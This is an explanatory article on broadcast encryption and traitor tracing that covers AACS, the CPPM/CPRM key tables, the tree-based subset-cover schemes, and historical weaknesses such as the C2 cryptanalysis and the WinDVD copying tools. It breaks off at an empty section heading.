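# Broadcast encryption and traitor tracing in practice: how AACS revoked players, why it lagged, and what this implies for AI chips

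## The problem: locking out one device among millions that cannot be contacted

Broadcast encryption is a way to send one encrypted message that every device can read except those the sender excludes. Traitor tracing means finding out whose keys pirates are using, so the sender knows which devices to exclude. Cryptographers formulated both problems in the early 1990s, usually with pay television as the example. About a decade later, the film and electronics industries built methods for solving both into the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. The same problem arises whenever someone wants to disable one compromised device and leave millions of similar ones running, and AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, are a recent candidate.

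The hard case is a disc player with no network connection. The manufacturer stores secret keys in it, and after the sale nobody can change them. Any new information has to reach the player on a disc. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, gave such devices their name: a stateless receiver decrypts using only the current transmission and the secrets it was built with. (A real AACS player does store a little, such as a list of withdrawn discs, but it computes its decryption keys from the disc and its factory secrets alone.)

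The licensing body revokes a stateless player by preparing later discs that the player's keys cannot decrypt, and the player itself does not change.

Connected devices are easier to lock out. In *A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems*, Sui (2008) contrasts disc players with "stateful" receivers such as pay-TV boxes, whose secrets the operator can replace regularly. After revoking one subscriber, the operator can send all the others a new key. Naor and colleagues point out that if discs used such a scheme, each disc might have to include the entire history of revocations, because the player doesn't store it.

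### Why the obvious schemes fail

AACS encrypts films with a symmetric cipher, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. Every player must therefore hold a film's key or be able to compute it. The simplest design puts the same key in every player. If one owner extracts that key, they can decrypt every disc, and the licensing body has no remedy, because a disc that didn't use the leaked key would not play on any player.

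The Content Scramble System (CSS), which has protected DVDs since 1996, was similar to this. According to Sui, it had 409 player keys. Each manufacturer received a subset of them, and each disc carried its disc key encrypted under all 409. The DVD licensing body could have dropped a leaked key from new discs, but then a great many players whose owners had done nothing wrong could not have played those discs. CSS keys were also only 40 bits long, short enough to find by trying them all, and DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, had been in circulation since 1999.

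At the other extreme, each player has its own key, and the message contains a separate entry for each player. The sender can revoke a player by leaving out its entry, but a message to a million players needs a million entries. *Renewable Traitor Tracing* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2007) puts the market for high-definition discs at a billion players or more. An AACS key takes 16 bytes, so a billion entries would fill 16 gigabytes, well over half of a single-layer Blu-ray disc.

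One can also shift the whole burden to the player by creating a key for every possible group of players and giving each player the keys of all the groups it belongs to. The sender then encrypts once, with the key of the group that contains exactly the permitted players. But each of *n* players belongs to 2^(n−1) groups, so with only 40 players, each would have to store about 550 billion keys.

In *Broadcast Encryption*, the 1993 paper that named the field, Fiat and Naor looked for schemes that keep both the transmission and each player's storage small. They started by giving each player every key except its own. With four players, A, B, C and D, and one key for each, A receives the keys of B, C and D, and likewise for the rest. To exclude A, the sender encrypts under A's key, which everybody except A holds. To exclude both A and B, the sender combines their two keys into one. C and D hold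 both keys and can compute the combination, but A and B each lack one of the two.

But if the owners of A and B pool their keys, they have both halves and the scheme breaks. Fiat and Naor added a parameter *k*, the number of excluded players who can pool their keys and still fail to decrypt the message. The four-player scheme has *k* = 1. To reach a higher *k* in the same way, the sender needs a key for every set of up to *k* players, and the number of such sets soon becomes impractically large. Their best general construction needs far fewer keys. For *n* players, each player stores on the order of k log k log n keys and the sender transmits on the order of k² log² k log n encrypted items, however many players are entitled to the message.

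The designer must still guess *k* before the first player goes on sale. This is hard for a consumer product with a life of decades, since nobody controls how many players pirates will take apart. The tree schemes that Naor and colleagues later devised, one of which AACS uses, need no such bound. Their headers grow with the number of revoked players instead of the number sold. They also reuse the idea of a key that every device except the excluded one can compute.

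To exclude a player, the sender must first know which one to exclude. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) introduced schemes for tracing the source of a leak when many parties hold the sensitive data. In later usage, a traitor is a device whose keys pirates have used, whether or not its owner intended it. A later version of Fiat and Naor's paper on broadcast encryption describes how to combine tracing with exclusion. In their example, a pay-TV subscriber opens a decoder and duplicates it. The operator obtains a duplicate, traces at least one traitor from it, and removes that traitor from the list of permitted receivers. If the duplicate still works because its maker used keys from several decoders, the operator repeats the process until it stops working.

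### Header and body

Encrypting a whole film separately for each group of players would be absurd, so practical schemes split the message in two. The sender picks a fresh random key K, the session key, and encrypts the film M with it once. This is the body. The header contains K itself, encrypted separately for each of several groups of players. If the groups have long-lived keys L₁ to Lₘ, the complete message is

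(1, …, m, E(L₁, K), …, E(Lₘ, K)) ; F(K, M)

where E and F are encryption methods and the numbers 1 to m identify the groups. A permitted player searches the header for a group it belongs to, decrypts K with that group's key, and decrypts the film with K. A revoked player belongs to none of the listed groups and gets no further.

The groups in the header form a cover, meaning that together they contain every non-revoked device and no revoked one. Each additional group adds one short entry to the header and leaves the body unchanged. Of the two extreme schemes above, the one with individual keys needs a cover of millions of single-device groups, while the one with a key for every subset needs only one group. A workable scheme must use groups that allow a small cover for any set of revoked devices without requiring each device to store too many keys.

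### AACS and its chain of keys

Eight companies founded AACS in July 2004: Disney, IBM, Intel, Matsushita (now Panasonic), Microsoft, Sony, Toshiba and Warner Brothers. Their licensing body, AACS LA, issues keys to player manufacturers and supplies the headers that disc factories press onto discs. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) sets out the system's aims, which were to use a published encryption algorithm, limit access to licensed products, support revoking the keys of individual compromised devices, and confine output and recording to approved methods. The system was also meant to run on both general-purpose computers and dedicated players, without legitimate users noticing it. *AACS Spec Prerecorded Final 0.953* (2019), which covers factory-made discs, adds the aim of robust protection for offline playback.

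In AACS the header is the media key block (MKB), and the key inside it is the media key. Two more keys sit between the media key and the film, so a player uses each key to get the next. The right-hand column follows from the design and assumes that the pirate also has the disc and can read its identifiers.

| Key | How the player obtains it | What a leak opens |
|---|---|---|
| Device keys | The manufacturer stores a set of 253 in the player | Every disc made before their revocation |
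| Processing key | The player computes it from a device key | Every disc whose MKB has an entry under that key |
| Media key | The player decrypts the matching MKB entry with the processing key | Every disc with that MKB and media key |
| Volume unique key | The player computes it from the media key and the disc's volume ID | Discs that share both, typically one release |
| Title key | The player decrypts it with the volume unique key | One title, on all discs that use the same title key |

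The title key then decrypts the film. All these keys are 128 bits long, and the cipher throughout is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public standard. (Early AACS players also hold sequence keys, a second set that makes different players decrypt slightly different versions of a film.)

The volume ID guards against plain copying. The disc factory writes this identifier in a place that consumer recorders cannot write to. A bit-for-bit copy of the rest of the disc therefore lacks an ingredient of the volume unique key. With Km for the media key and IDv for the volume ID, the formula is

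Kvu = AES-G(Km, IDv), where AES-G(x, y) = AES-decrypt(x, y) XOR y

and XOR compares two strings bit by bit. AES-G is a one-way function, easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse, so somebody who knows the volume unique key and the volume ID of a film still cannot work back to the media key. The step from device key to processing key is one-way too.

This limits the damage from a leak low in the chain. It also gives pirates a choice of what to leak, because someone who has extracted a player's device keys can compute everything below them and publish any link while keeping the links above it secret.

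### Clone attacks and anonymous attacks

Jin and Lotspiech worked on content protection at IBM, and AACS adopted their tracing methods. Their 2009 paper, *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection*, sorts piracy by what the pirate distributes. In a clone attack, the pirate extracts device keys from one or more players and builds them into a device or program that decrypts discs. In an anonymous attack, the pirate keeps the device keys hidden and distributes only the media key, title keys or the decrypted film.

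Investigators can test a clone with specially prepared media key blocks and deduce whose keys it contains from which blocks it can decrypt. AACS LA can then revoke those keys, and the clone fails on new discs. Naor and colleagues designed their scheme for this case. They assumed that reverse engineering or sloppy manufacturing would compromise some players, and aimed to make the resulting clones useless.

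In an anonymous attack, the attacker leaks a media key or a decrypted film. In the basic scheme, every player computes the same media key from a given disc and decrypts the same film, so, as Jin and Lotspiech observed in 2007, neither the key nor the film can identify the player it came from. AACS LA can still revoke players, but it doesn't know which one to revoke. The remedy is to make different players compute different keys and decrypt slightly different versions of the film, so that a leaked copy helps narrow down which player it came from.

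Revocation and tracing also place conflicting demands on how players share keys. When many players share each key, revocation takes less header space because one entry serves them all, but tracing is slower because a leaked key points to a larger group. Jin and Lotspiech describe early AACS as running a separate scheme for each task for this reason, and they considered the whole system only as strong as the weaker scheme.

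AACS LA thought the power of revocation might push attackers from the first kind of attack to the second, so that they would give up clones and hide the compromised players. It called the second kind "more expensive and more legally risky", since the attacker must keep a server running to hand out keys or films. The point about expense seems right for films, which run to many gigabytes. It is much weaker for keys, because a title key is 16 bytes and a list covering ten thousand titles would fit in an email attachment.

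Even perfect tracing and revocation would not stop pirates from distributing copies through a channel of their own, a problem Naor and colleagues explicitly excluded from their scope. They define a copyright protection mechanism as one that creates a legal channel of distribution and prevents its abuse, so that pirates should have to build their own. Their example is cable television, where pirates would have to lay their own cable network. They leave the fight against such channels to other means, with revocation at most a deterrent. Laying cable is expensive, but films on disc faced a much cheaper rival channel because, as Sui noted in 2008, online distribution lets illegal copies spread quickly and in large numbers. Once one player anywhere has decrypted a film and the player's owner has put the result online, nobody who downloads it needs a key.

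## Key tables: CPPM and CPRM on DVD-Audio discs and memory cards

Before AACS, the electronics industry built covers from a table of keys, a simpler structure than a tree. According to Sui, the 4C Entity, a licensing body founded by IBM, Intel, Matsushita and Toshiba, released two such systems in 2000. Content Protection for Pre-recorded Media (CPPM) is for factory-made discs, mainly DVD-Audio, a music format. Content Protection for Recordable Media (CPRM) is for material that people record or download onto DVDs and memory cards. All four companies later helped found AACS.

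### One key from every column

The table has A rows and C columns, with a different key in each cell. Every device receives one key from each column. Devices that share a key form a group, so there are A × C groups and each device belongs to C of them. To revoke some devices, the 4C Entity stops using every key that any of them holds and encrypts the media key under keys that remain. A device can still read new discs if at least one of its C keys remains in use.

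Sui gives an example with three rows and two columns. The keys in the first column are a, b and c, and those in the second are x, y and z. Each player has one key from each column, so the system can have nine players with different pairs. If pirates extract the keys of players ax and az, the 4C Entity has to retire a, x and z. Player ay can still use y, and the other six players can still use b or c, so every innocent player keeps a working key.

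If the compromised players are ax and cz, the 4C Entity has to retire a, c, x and z, which leaves only b and y. Players az and cx hold neither of these and can't play new discs, although nobody has tampered with them. If the pirates have compromised ax, by and cz, they hold all six keys, and no header can exclude them without excluding every other player.

A device processes the actual media key block (MKB) one column at a time, according to the common volume of the 4C Entity's *Content Protection for Recordable Media Specification* (2010). The first record covers one column and has an entry for each row. The device uses its key from that column to decrypt the entry for its row. If the key is still in use, the result is the media key. If not, the result is an intermediate key that decrypts the record for another column, where the device tries again. If no device has been revoked, one column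 is enough, because every device has a key from it.

A revoked device processes all the records and gets a value of all zeros, which is never used as a real media key. It must then stop. The manufacturer decides what the owner sees, and the specification suggests a diagnostic code for a service technician. An innocent player whose keys have all been retired gets the same value, so a technician could not distinguish the two from the result.

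### The revocation budget

How often does this happen to innocent players? Suppose that the 4C Entity assigns keys at random and that the *r* revoked devices are a random selection too. Take one innocent player and one column. Any given revoked device has the same key there with probability 1/A, so the chance that none of them has it is (1 − 1/A)^r. The player therefore loses its key in that column with probability 1 − (1 − 1/A)^r. Since the columns are independent, the chance of losing the keys in all C columns is

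P = (1 − (1 − 1/A)^r)^C

When A is large, (1 − 1/A)^r is close to e^(−r/A). For a fixed number of columns, the damage then depends almost entirely on the ratio of revoked devices to rows. With 16 columns and 100 million innocent players, the formula gives:

| Revoked devices | Chance that an innocent player loses all its keys | Expected number of innocent players lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many as rows (r = A/2) | 0.000033% | 33 |
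| As many as rows (r = A) | 0.065% | 65,000 |
| Twice as many as rows (r = 2A) | 9.8% | 9.8 million |

Four times as many revocations cause about 300,000 times as much damage. The licensing body can therefore make only roughly A revocations. Like Fiat and Naor's *k*, this limit must be fixed in advance. The licensing body could add rows for new players later, but old players would still have only their old keys. Naor and colleagues, who analysed CPRM as a predecessor of their own scheme, likewise conclude that the number of revocations must stay below A to keep such losses rare.

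The space for the header limits A. The memory card volume of the 4C Entity's *Content Protection for Recordable Media Specification* (2010) limits an MKB to 65,536 bytes and 16 columns of 500 rows. Each entry takes 8 bytes, so a full table needs 64,000 bytes and just fits. By the formula, an SD card can support about 500 random revocations before losses reach tens of thousands of players per 100 million.

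DVD-Audio discs have more room, with 3 megabytes for the header. Naor and colleagues estimated that CPRM's method could revoke up to about 10,000 devices in that space, a twenty-fifth as many as their subset difference scheme could. The estimate seems to assume that very few innocent players would be disabled. If the table had 16 columns, as on SD cards, 3 megabytes would hold about 24,000 rows, and 10,000 random revocations would disable only a handful of innocent players in 100 million.

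These figures depend on random assignment, and according to Sui the available specifications did not disclose how the 4C Entity assigned keys. The 4C Entity could in principle have avoided collateral damage by giving each device its own row, but a table of 500 rows would then serve only 500 devices. Using every possible combination allows A^C devices, far more than anyone could sell, but leaves the system exposed to the kind of pooling in Sui's example. Pirates who could choose which players to open would also do more damage than the formula predicts, because revoking A random players leaves about 37 percent of the keys in each column in use, while revoking A players with no keys in common leaves none.

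### Blank cards and recorders

On recordable media, both the recorder and the player need the media key. The card manufacturer writes the MKB and a unique identifier onto each blank card. The identifier serves the same purpose as the volume ID on an AACS disc. The recorder combines it with the media key to encrypt the title key, so encrypted files copied to another card can't be decrypted there. A device revoked by the card's MKB can neither record protected material on the card nor play it.

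Each SD card carries sixteen MKBs for different applications, such as audio and video, and the 4C Entity issues separate device keys for each group of applications. Keys extracted from a music player therefore don't decrypt recordings from another group.

Writable media can also receive revocations after they leave the factory. A recorder may obtain a newer MKB, for example with downloaded music, encrypt its entries under the card's existing media key, and write it to the card as an extension. A device needs the media key from the old MKB to use the new one, so an extension can exclude more devices but never readmit a revoked one. Writing extensions is optional for recorders, but players and recorders for applications that support extensions must apply any they find.

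An authorised machine, such as a shop kiosk, can also update an SD card by replacing one of its MKBs and re-encrypting the title keys to match. The machine must first authenticate to the card twice, once with a master MKB and once with the MKB it will replace. Only some of the sixteen MKBs accept these updates. The master MKB does not, so it can't be updated to lock a compromised kiosk out of cards already in circulation.

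The 4C Entity's documents confirm most of the reported uses. 4C Entity's *Technologies* lists recordable DVDs, SD cards and Secure CompactFlash cards for CPRM. The organisation's general description of CPPM mentions only read-only media, but Naor and colleagues and Sui both name DVD-Audio. CPRM is also widely associated with home recordings of Japanese digital television. The 4C Entity's home page mentions a version of CPRM for the DVD Video Recording format, which home recorders use, but not Japanese broadcasts.

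According to the same page, the 4C Entity published specifications in 2011 for protecting e-books on SD cards. That December it also changed how CPRM handled analogue video outputs, so that AACS could accept CPRM as a destination for authorised copies of AACS-protected films, except in the DVD Video Recording format.

### How the protection failed

In July 2005 somebody released tools for copying DVD-Audio discs with WinDVD, a licensed software player made by InterVideo. Stereophile's *Breaking the Code* recounts that the tools altered WinDVD so that, after decrypting the music itself, it wrote the result to the hard drive instead of sending it to the sound card. The person credited with distributing the tools soon withdrew them after a call from a law firm. By then CDRinfo's *DVD Audio Encryption Scheme Cracked* (2005) had reported that CPPM was broken.

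That headline was wrong about the encryption, because the tools didn't extract any keys or break a cipher. A licensed player processed the MKB correctly, and the tools copied the music after the player had decrypted it. The owner of a disc still ended up with an unprotected file. One safeguard remained, an inaudible watermark in the music. High Fidelity Review reported that if somebody burned the copied music onto a blank disc, a DVD-Audio player would stop after thirty seconds. But the watermark only prevented playback on machines that check for it.

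CPPM has no way to trace traitors, and Sui found it unclear how the 4C Entity would learn which devices to revoke. The 4C Entity hardly needed tracing in this case, because everyone knew the program was WinDVD. It could have revoked WinDVD's keys on later discs, but the altered program would still have worked on discs already sold. Honest users might also have lost access to new discs until they received an update, since the specification allows many devices to share one set of keys.

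Four years later, cryptographers found weaknesses in the cipher itself. CPPM and CPRM use C2, also called Cryptomeria, which has 56-bit keys and a secret substitution table, the S-box, that replaces each byte with another. The 4C Entity gave the S-box only to licensees. It contains 2,048 bits, so trying every possible S-box is infeasible. A group of volunteers had earlier tried to find a C2 key by brute force, but failed because they had guessed the S-box wrong.

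At the CRYPTO conference in 2009, Borghoff, Knudsen and colleagues, in *Cryptanalysis of C2*, presented attacks for three situations:

| What the attacker knows or controls | What the attack recovers | Work, in C2 encryptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the key | The S-box | 2^24 (about 17 million) |
| Knows the S-box | The key | 2^48, against 2^56 for trying every key |
| Knows neither | Both | 2^53.5 |

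The first attack exploits the way C2 expands its key, which for certain keys uses only three entries of the S-box. The attacker can guess those three, test each guess on a message prepared in advance, and then work out the other entries. The group recovered a complete S-box in under 30 seconds on an ordinary PC and thought the attack would work on real devices.

The other two attacks are less practical. They rely on patterns of differences between messages that pass through much of the cipher whatever the S-box contains, and they require a device that will encrypt and decrypt enormous numbers of chosen messages. Borghoff and colleagues noted that with a known S-box, trying all the keys might be faster in practice, because many computers can share the work. The first attack is therefore the important one, since it takes little computation and, once the S-box is known, C2 is protected only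 by a 56-bit key, which was already too short by 2009.

Revocation can retire individual keys, but it can't fix a weak cipher, because every player already sold uses C2 to process the MKB and new media have to work in those players. This constraint is visible in AES-CPRM, an enhanced version that the 4C Entity included in its 2010 specification in response to C2's age. AES-CPRM encrypts the recorded material and its title keys with AES and 128-bit keys, but the MKB and the authentication between card and player still use C2 with 56-bit keys. A device derives the 128-bit key that protects the title keys by expanding the 56-bit key with another confidential value, so the extra strength depends on keeping that value secret.

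### No known revocation

There seems to be no public record of the 4C Entity issuing an MKB that revoked a device, even after the WinDVD affair. The announcements on its home page date from 2011 and 2012 and deal with specifications and licence terms. This is weak evidence that no device was revoked, because the 4C Entity supplies MKBs to media manufacturers and may never have announced a revocation publicly. Every MKB contains an unencrypted revision number, which starts at zero and increases each time the 4C Entity updates the revocation information. Somebody with a large enough collection of discs and cards could settle the question by looking for a number above zero.

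In May 2026, 4C Entity's *Licensing* page still invited applications for CPPM, CPRM and C2 licences and advertised "vast market opportunities" to manufacturers. The newest announcement on the site's home page that spring was from July 2012.

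## Dividing devices by a tree: the complete subtree and subset difference schemes

Revoking a player with the key tables of CPPM and CPRM can also disable innocent players, and the tables' designer has to fix the approximate number of revocations in advance. In 2001 Naor and colleagues published two schemes without these limits, complete subtree and subset difference. Both arrange the devices as the leaves of a tree. AACS adopted subset difference, which AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) also calls the "NNL-Tree", after its inventors' initials.

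Both schemes belong to a family that Naor and colleagues named subset-cover. The designer of such a scheme defines a collection of groups and creates a long-lived key for each. Every device receives secrets from which it can compute the keys of all its groups. The sender then prepares the header with the keys of a cover. CPRM almost fits this description, but its groups can't always cover every innocent device.

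A scheme is then a choice of groups, a way of giving devices the keys, and a method for finding the cover. Naor and colleagues judged schemes by the length of the header, the number of keys each device stores, and the work each device does to decrypt. They called a scheme flexible if the storage doesn't depend on how many devices the sender will revoke. Both tree schemes are flexible.

The tree is only a way of organising keys, and the devices never communicate with each other. With eight devices, numbered 0 to 7, it looks like this:

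```
                  0-7
             /           \
         0-3               4-7
        /    \            /    \
     0-1      2-3      4-5      6-7
     / \      / \      / \      / \
    0   1    2   3    4   5    6   7
```

Each node is named after the devices below it. A branch is a node and everything below it. For *N* devices, where *N* is a power of two, the tree has log *N* levels below the top node, or root, which makes three levels in the example (all logarithms here are to base 2).

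### Complete subtree

In the complete subtree scheme, the groups are the branches. There are 2N − 1 of them, counting single leaves, and the licensing body picks an independent random key for each. A device stores the log N + 1 keys for the nodes on the path from the root to its leaf. Device 0 stores four keys, for the nodes 0-7, 0-3, 0-1 and 0.

To revoke devices, the sender marks every node on the paths from their leaves up to the root. A marked node has a revoked device below it, so the sender can't use that node's key. Each unmarked node directly below a marked one is the top of a branch without revoked devices, and these branches form the cover.

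Suppose the sender revokes devices 2 and 5. The marked nodes are leaves 2 and 5, 2-3, 4-5, 0-3, 4-7 and the root. The cover is {0,1}, {3}, {4} and {6,7}. Device 0 finds the entry for 0-1 in the header and decrypts it. Devices 2 and 5 hold only the keys of marked nodes, so they can't decrypt any entry.

The header needs at most *r* log N entries for *r* revocations, because revoking a device marks log N nodes below the root, and each of those has at most one unmarked neighbour under the same parent. But the paths merge near the root, which lowers the maximum to about *r* log(N/*r*). The worst case arises when the revoked devices are spread evenly, so that the tree consists of *r* branches with N/*r* devices and one revocation each, and each branch needs log(N/*r*) groups. The example is such a case, since 2 × log(8/2) = 4. *A set theoretic approach to broadcast encryption* (Martin, 2005) derives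 the exact maximum when *r* is not a power of two. For 1,000 revocations among 2^31 devices, this lowers the figure from 21,034 entries to 21,024.

### Subset difference

Complete subtree is wasteful when a large branch contains a single revoked device. In a tree of 2^31 devices, the sender needs 31 entries to exclude one. Subset difference can cover the rest of such a branch with one group, because its groups have the form "all devices below node *i*, except those below node *j*", where *j* is somewhere below *i*. One additional group contains every device, for use when there are no revocations. The eight-device tree has 35 subset difference groups, compared with 15 for complete subtree.

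To find the cover, the sender starts with the same marked paths and works upwards:

1. Choose two revoked leaves whose paths meet at a node *v* that has no other revoked leaf below it.
2. Look at the two children of *v*, each of which has one of the chosen leaves below it. For each child, add the group "everything below this child, except the chosen leaf". Skip this if the child is the chosen leaf itself.
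3. Treat the whole branch below *v* as a single revoked leaf, and repeat.
4. When only one revoked leaf remains, add the group "everything except this leaf", unless the leaf is now the root.

In the example, the paths from 2 and 5 meet at the root, whose children are 0-3 and 4-7. The sender adds "0-3 except 2", which is {0,1,3}, and "4-7 except 5", which is {4,6,7}. The root then counts as a revoked leaf, and the procedure ends with two groups instead of four.

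Each round adds at most two groups and reduces the number of revoked leaves by one. After r − 1 rounds there are at most 2r − 2 groups, and the last step adds at most one more, so the maximum is 2r − 1. Revoking devices 0 and 2 would reach this maximum with three groups, {1}, {3} and {4,5,6,7}.

The average is lower. Naor and colleagues proved that r randomly chosen revocations need at most 1.38r groups on average, and their simulations gave about 1.25r. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar later confirmed the simulations by calculation in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm* (2011). In a very large tree, the average is 1.25 groups per revocation for two revoked devices and about 1.24 for larger numbers. With two revoked devices, half of all pairs lie on opposite sides of the root and almost always need two groups, while nearly all the others need three, so the average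 is 2.5 groups per pair, or 1.25 per revocation.

Revoking neighbouring devices takes even fewer groups, because the sender can exclude them together as one branch. *Subset-Difference based Key Management for Secure Multicast* (Lotspiech, Naor and Naor, 2001) gives an example with 32 devices, 12 of them revoked, several side by side. Subset difference covers the remaining 20 with six groups, while complete subtree would need ten.

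### Seven labels in place of seventeen keys

Subset difference has a storage problem because each device belongs to so many groups. Device 0 is in 17 of the 35. In a tree of 2^31 devices, each device is in about 8.6 billion groups, whose keys would take 137 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Each device instead stores a small number of secrets, called labels, and computes the key it needs from them.

The computation uses a pseudorandom generator G, a function that turns a random string S into three strings of the same length: a left part G_L(S), a middle part G_M(S) and a right part G_R(S). Without S, nobody can feasibly distinguish the three parts from random strings.

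For each node *i* above the leaves, the licensing body picks a random label and derives a label from it for every node below *i*. If a node has the label S, its left child gets G_L(S) and its right child gets G_R(S). The key for the group "*i* except *j*" is G_M of the label that *j* received in the labelling that started at *i*. The labellings are independent, so node 2-3 has one label from the labelling that starts at 0-7 and an unrelated one from the labelling that starts at 0-3.

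A device must be able to compute the key for "*i* except *j*" whenever it is below *i* but not below *j*. It therefore needs the labels of all the nodes that are not on its own path, and must not learn the labels of nodes that are. The licensing body achieves this by giving the device the labels of the nodes that branch directly off its path. The device can compute everything further down with G. Device 0 stores seven secrets:

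| Labelling starts at | Labels that device 0 stores |
|---|---|
| 0-7 | Those of 4-7, 2-3 and 1 |
| 0-3 | Those of 2-3 and 1 |
| 0-1 | That of 1 |
| (none) | The key for the group of all devices |

After devices 2 and 5 are revoked, device 0 needs the key for "0-3 except 2". In the labelling that starts at 0-3, it stores the label of node 2-3, written S. Leaf 2 is the left child of 2-3, so its label is G_L(S), and the key for the group is G_M(G_L(S)). Device 0 applies G twice to get this key and decrypts the entry. Device 1 also stores S and does the same. Device 3 stores the label of leaf 2 directly, so it applies G only once.

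Device 2 is also below 0-3, but from that labelling it has only the labels of 0-1 and 3. To compute its own label it would need S, and it can't run G backwards to find S from the label of 3.

A starting node *k* levels above a device contributes *k* labels. The device therefore stores 1 + 2 + … + log N labels and the key for the group of all devices, for a total of (log² N + log N)/2 + 1. In AACS, the labels are called device keys, and the key for a group is called the processing key.

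### Why pooling keys doesn't help

Unlike Fiat and Naor's four-player scheme, the tree schemes have to withstand a coalition of all the revoked devices. Naor and colleagues let this coalition choose messages for the sender to encrypt, feed bogus messages to honest devices and watch what happens, and use what it learns to decide which device to open next. The coalition succeeds if, once the sender has revoked all its devices, it can still distinguish an encrypted message of its choice from encrypted noise.

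The main condition for preventing this is key indistinguishability, which means that for every group, someone who has all the secrets of the devices outside the group still can't distinguish the group's key from a random string. The header contains the session key only encrypted under the keys of groups that have no revoked members. If those keys look random to the coalition and the cipher is sound, the entries reveal nothing about the session key.

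Complete subtree satisfies the condition automatically, because the keys are independent and no revoked device holds the key of any group in the cover.

The argument for subset difference depends on G. Suppose the sender revokes devices 2 and 3 together by using the group "0-7 except 2-3". Let S be the label of node 2-3 in the labelling that starts at 0-7. In that labelling, device 2 has the label of leaf 3, which is G_R(S), and device 3 has the label of leaf 2, which is G_L(S). The group's key is G_M(S). Since the three parts of G's output look like unrelated random strings, knowing the outer two doesn't help the devices find the middle one.

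This is why G has three parts even though each node has only two children. If the label S itself served as the key, devices 2 and 3 could tell it from a random value by applying G to a candidate and comparing the result with the labels they hold. Devices outside the branch below the starting node also cannot help a coalition, because they hold no labels from that node's labelling.

The security theorem also puts a number on the risk. If the coalition's advantage over random guessing is δ, then

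δ ≤ ε₁ + 2mw(ε₂ + 4wε₃)

where *m* is the largest possible number of groups in a cover and *w* is the number of groups in the whole scheme. The three ε terms are the advantages an attacker can gain against the cipher for the film, the cipher for the header and the key assignment. For complete subtree, ε₃ is zero. For subset difference with 2^31 devices, *w* is about 130 billion, and the bound contains its square, so the theorem gives a strong guarantee only if ε₂ and ε₃ are extremely small.

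### What each scheme costs

Slides published by the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, attribute to Lotspiech a figure of 2^31 leaves for AACS. With a tree of that size and 1,000 revoked devices, the costs are:

| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keys or labels in each device | log N + 1 = 32 | (log² N + log N)/2 + 1 = 497 |
| Maximum number of header entries | r log(N/r) ≈ 21,000 | 2r − 1 = 1,999 |
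| Average number, for random revocations | Close to the maximum | About 1,250 |
| Work to decrypt | One decryption | Up to 31 applications of G and one decryption |

At 16 bytes each, 497 labels take about 8 kilobytes. In return, the header entries shrink from about 340 kilobytes to 20, not counting the group identifiers. Either header would be negligible on a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc, but only the subset difference header would fit on an SD card, which has room for 64 kilobytes of header data.

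*Average-Case Analysis of Two Revocation Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Eagle, Omar and colleagues, 2006) showed that as the number of devices grows, the header length in either scheme varies little around its mean. But the analysis averaged over every possible set of permitted devices, and in most such sets about half of all devices are revoked, so the result is less informative about a disc system with few revocations.

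Any scheme's header has a minimum size, because someone with all the devices' secrets could identify the revoked devices by testing which ones can decrypt it. Naor and colleagues concluded that the header must contain at least as many bits as it takes to specify the revoked set. For 1,000 revoked devices out of 2^31, that is about 2.8 kilobytes, a seventh of what subset difference needs for its entries.

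They also showed that deriving keys from labels is essential. A lower bound by Luby and Staddon implies that if all group keys were independent, a scheme that revokes any two of 2^31 devices with at most three entries would require some device to store about 220,000 keys. With subset difference, each device stores 497.

### The comparison with CPRM

To compare their schemes with CPRM, Naor and colleagues assumed a key table with log N columns and r rows, where N is the number of devices and r is the number revoked. Under that assumption, CPRM sends r log N entries, about as many as complete subtree. With 2^31 devices, that is 31 entries per revocation, about 25 times the average for subset difference.

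They estimated that DVD-Audio's 3-megabyte header could hold about 10,000 revocations with CPRM and 250,000 with subset difference, a gain of the same factor. They attributed part of this gain to the ability to revoke whole branches at once, but did not publish the assumptions behind the figures, such as the number of devices and manufacturers.

The larger figure leaves only about 12 bytes for each revocation. That is plausible with 8-byte entries like CPRM's, but AACS uses 16-byte keys. At 1.25 entries per revocation, 3 megabytes would hold about 150,000 revocations, or fewer once group identifiers are included. This is still far more than CPRM could support.

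### Smaller devices or smaller headers

If 497 labels are too many, a designer can drop the groups that start in the top *h* levels of the tree, which splits it into 2^h separate trees. Each device then stores only ((log N − h)² + (log N − h))/2 + 1 secrets. The header grows by at most 2^h entries, because each separate tree without revocations now needs its own entry.

AACS seems to have taken this option. A reader's comment under the computer scientist Edward Felten's blog post *AACS* (2007) describes 512 independent trees with 22 levels each. That corresponds to *h* = 9, for which the formula gives 254 device keys, but AACS players have 253. This is probably because one leaf in each tree is reserved, as the comment suggests. If no player ever occupies that leaf, the sender can always exclude it and never needs the key that covers a whole tree. The extra entries take up at most 8 kilobytes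 per disc.

Halevy and Shamir proposed a different compromise in 2002, the layered subset difference scheme. As Bhattacherjee and Sarkar describe it, the designer divides the levels of the tree into √(log N) layers of equal height. Unless a group starts on a border between layers, its excluded branch must begin in the layer where the group starts. When the sender needs a group "*i* except *j*" that breaks this rule, it picks a node *k* on the border between them and uses two groups, "*i* except *k*" and "*k* except *j*".

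The header therefore at most doubles, while storage falls from order log² N to order (log N)^1.5. In a tree with 25 levels, enough for 33 million devices, each device would store 126 secrets instead of 326.

The sender can also shorten the entries themselves. The session key protects only one film, so it can be shorter than the long-lived keys. Normally this wouldn't save space, because a cipher such as AES produces 16 bytes even for a shorter input. Naor and colleagues suggested that the sender publish one random block and encrypt it under each group's key. The sender then truncates each result to the session key's length and XORs it with the session key to make that group's entry. With a 56-bit session key, each entry takes 7 bytes, and the group keys keep their full length.

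### Whole branches and unused leaves

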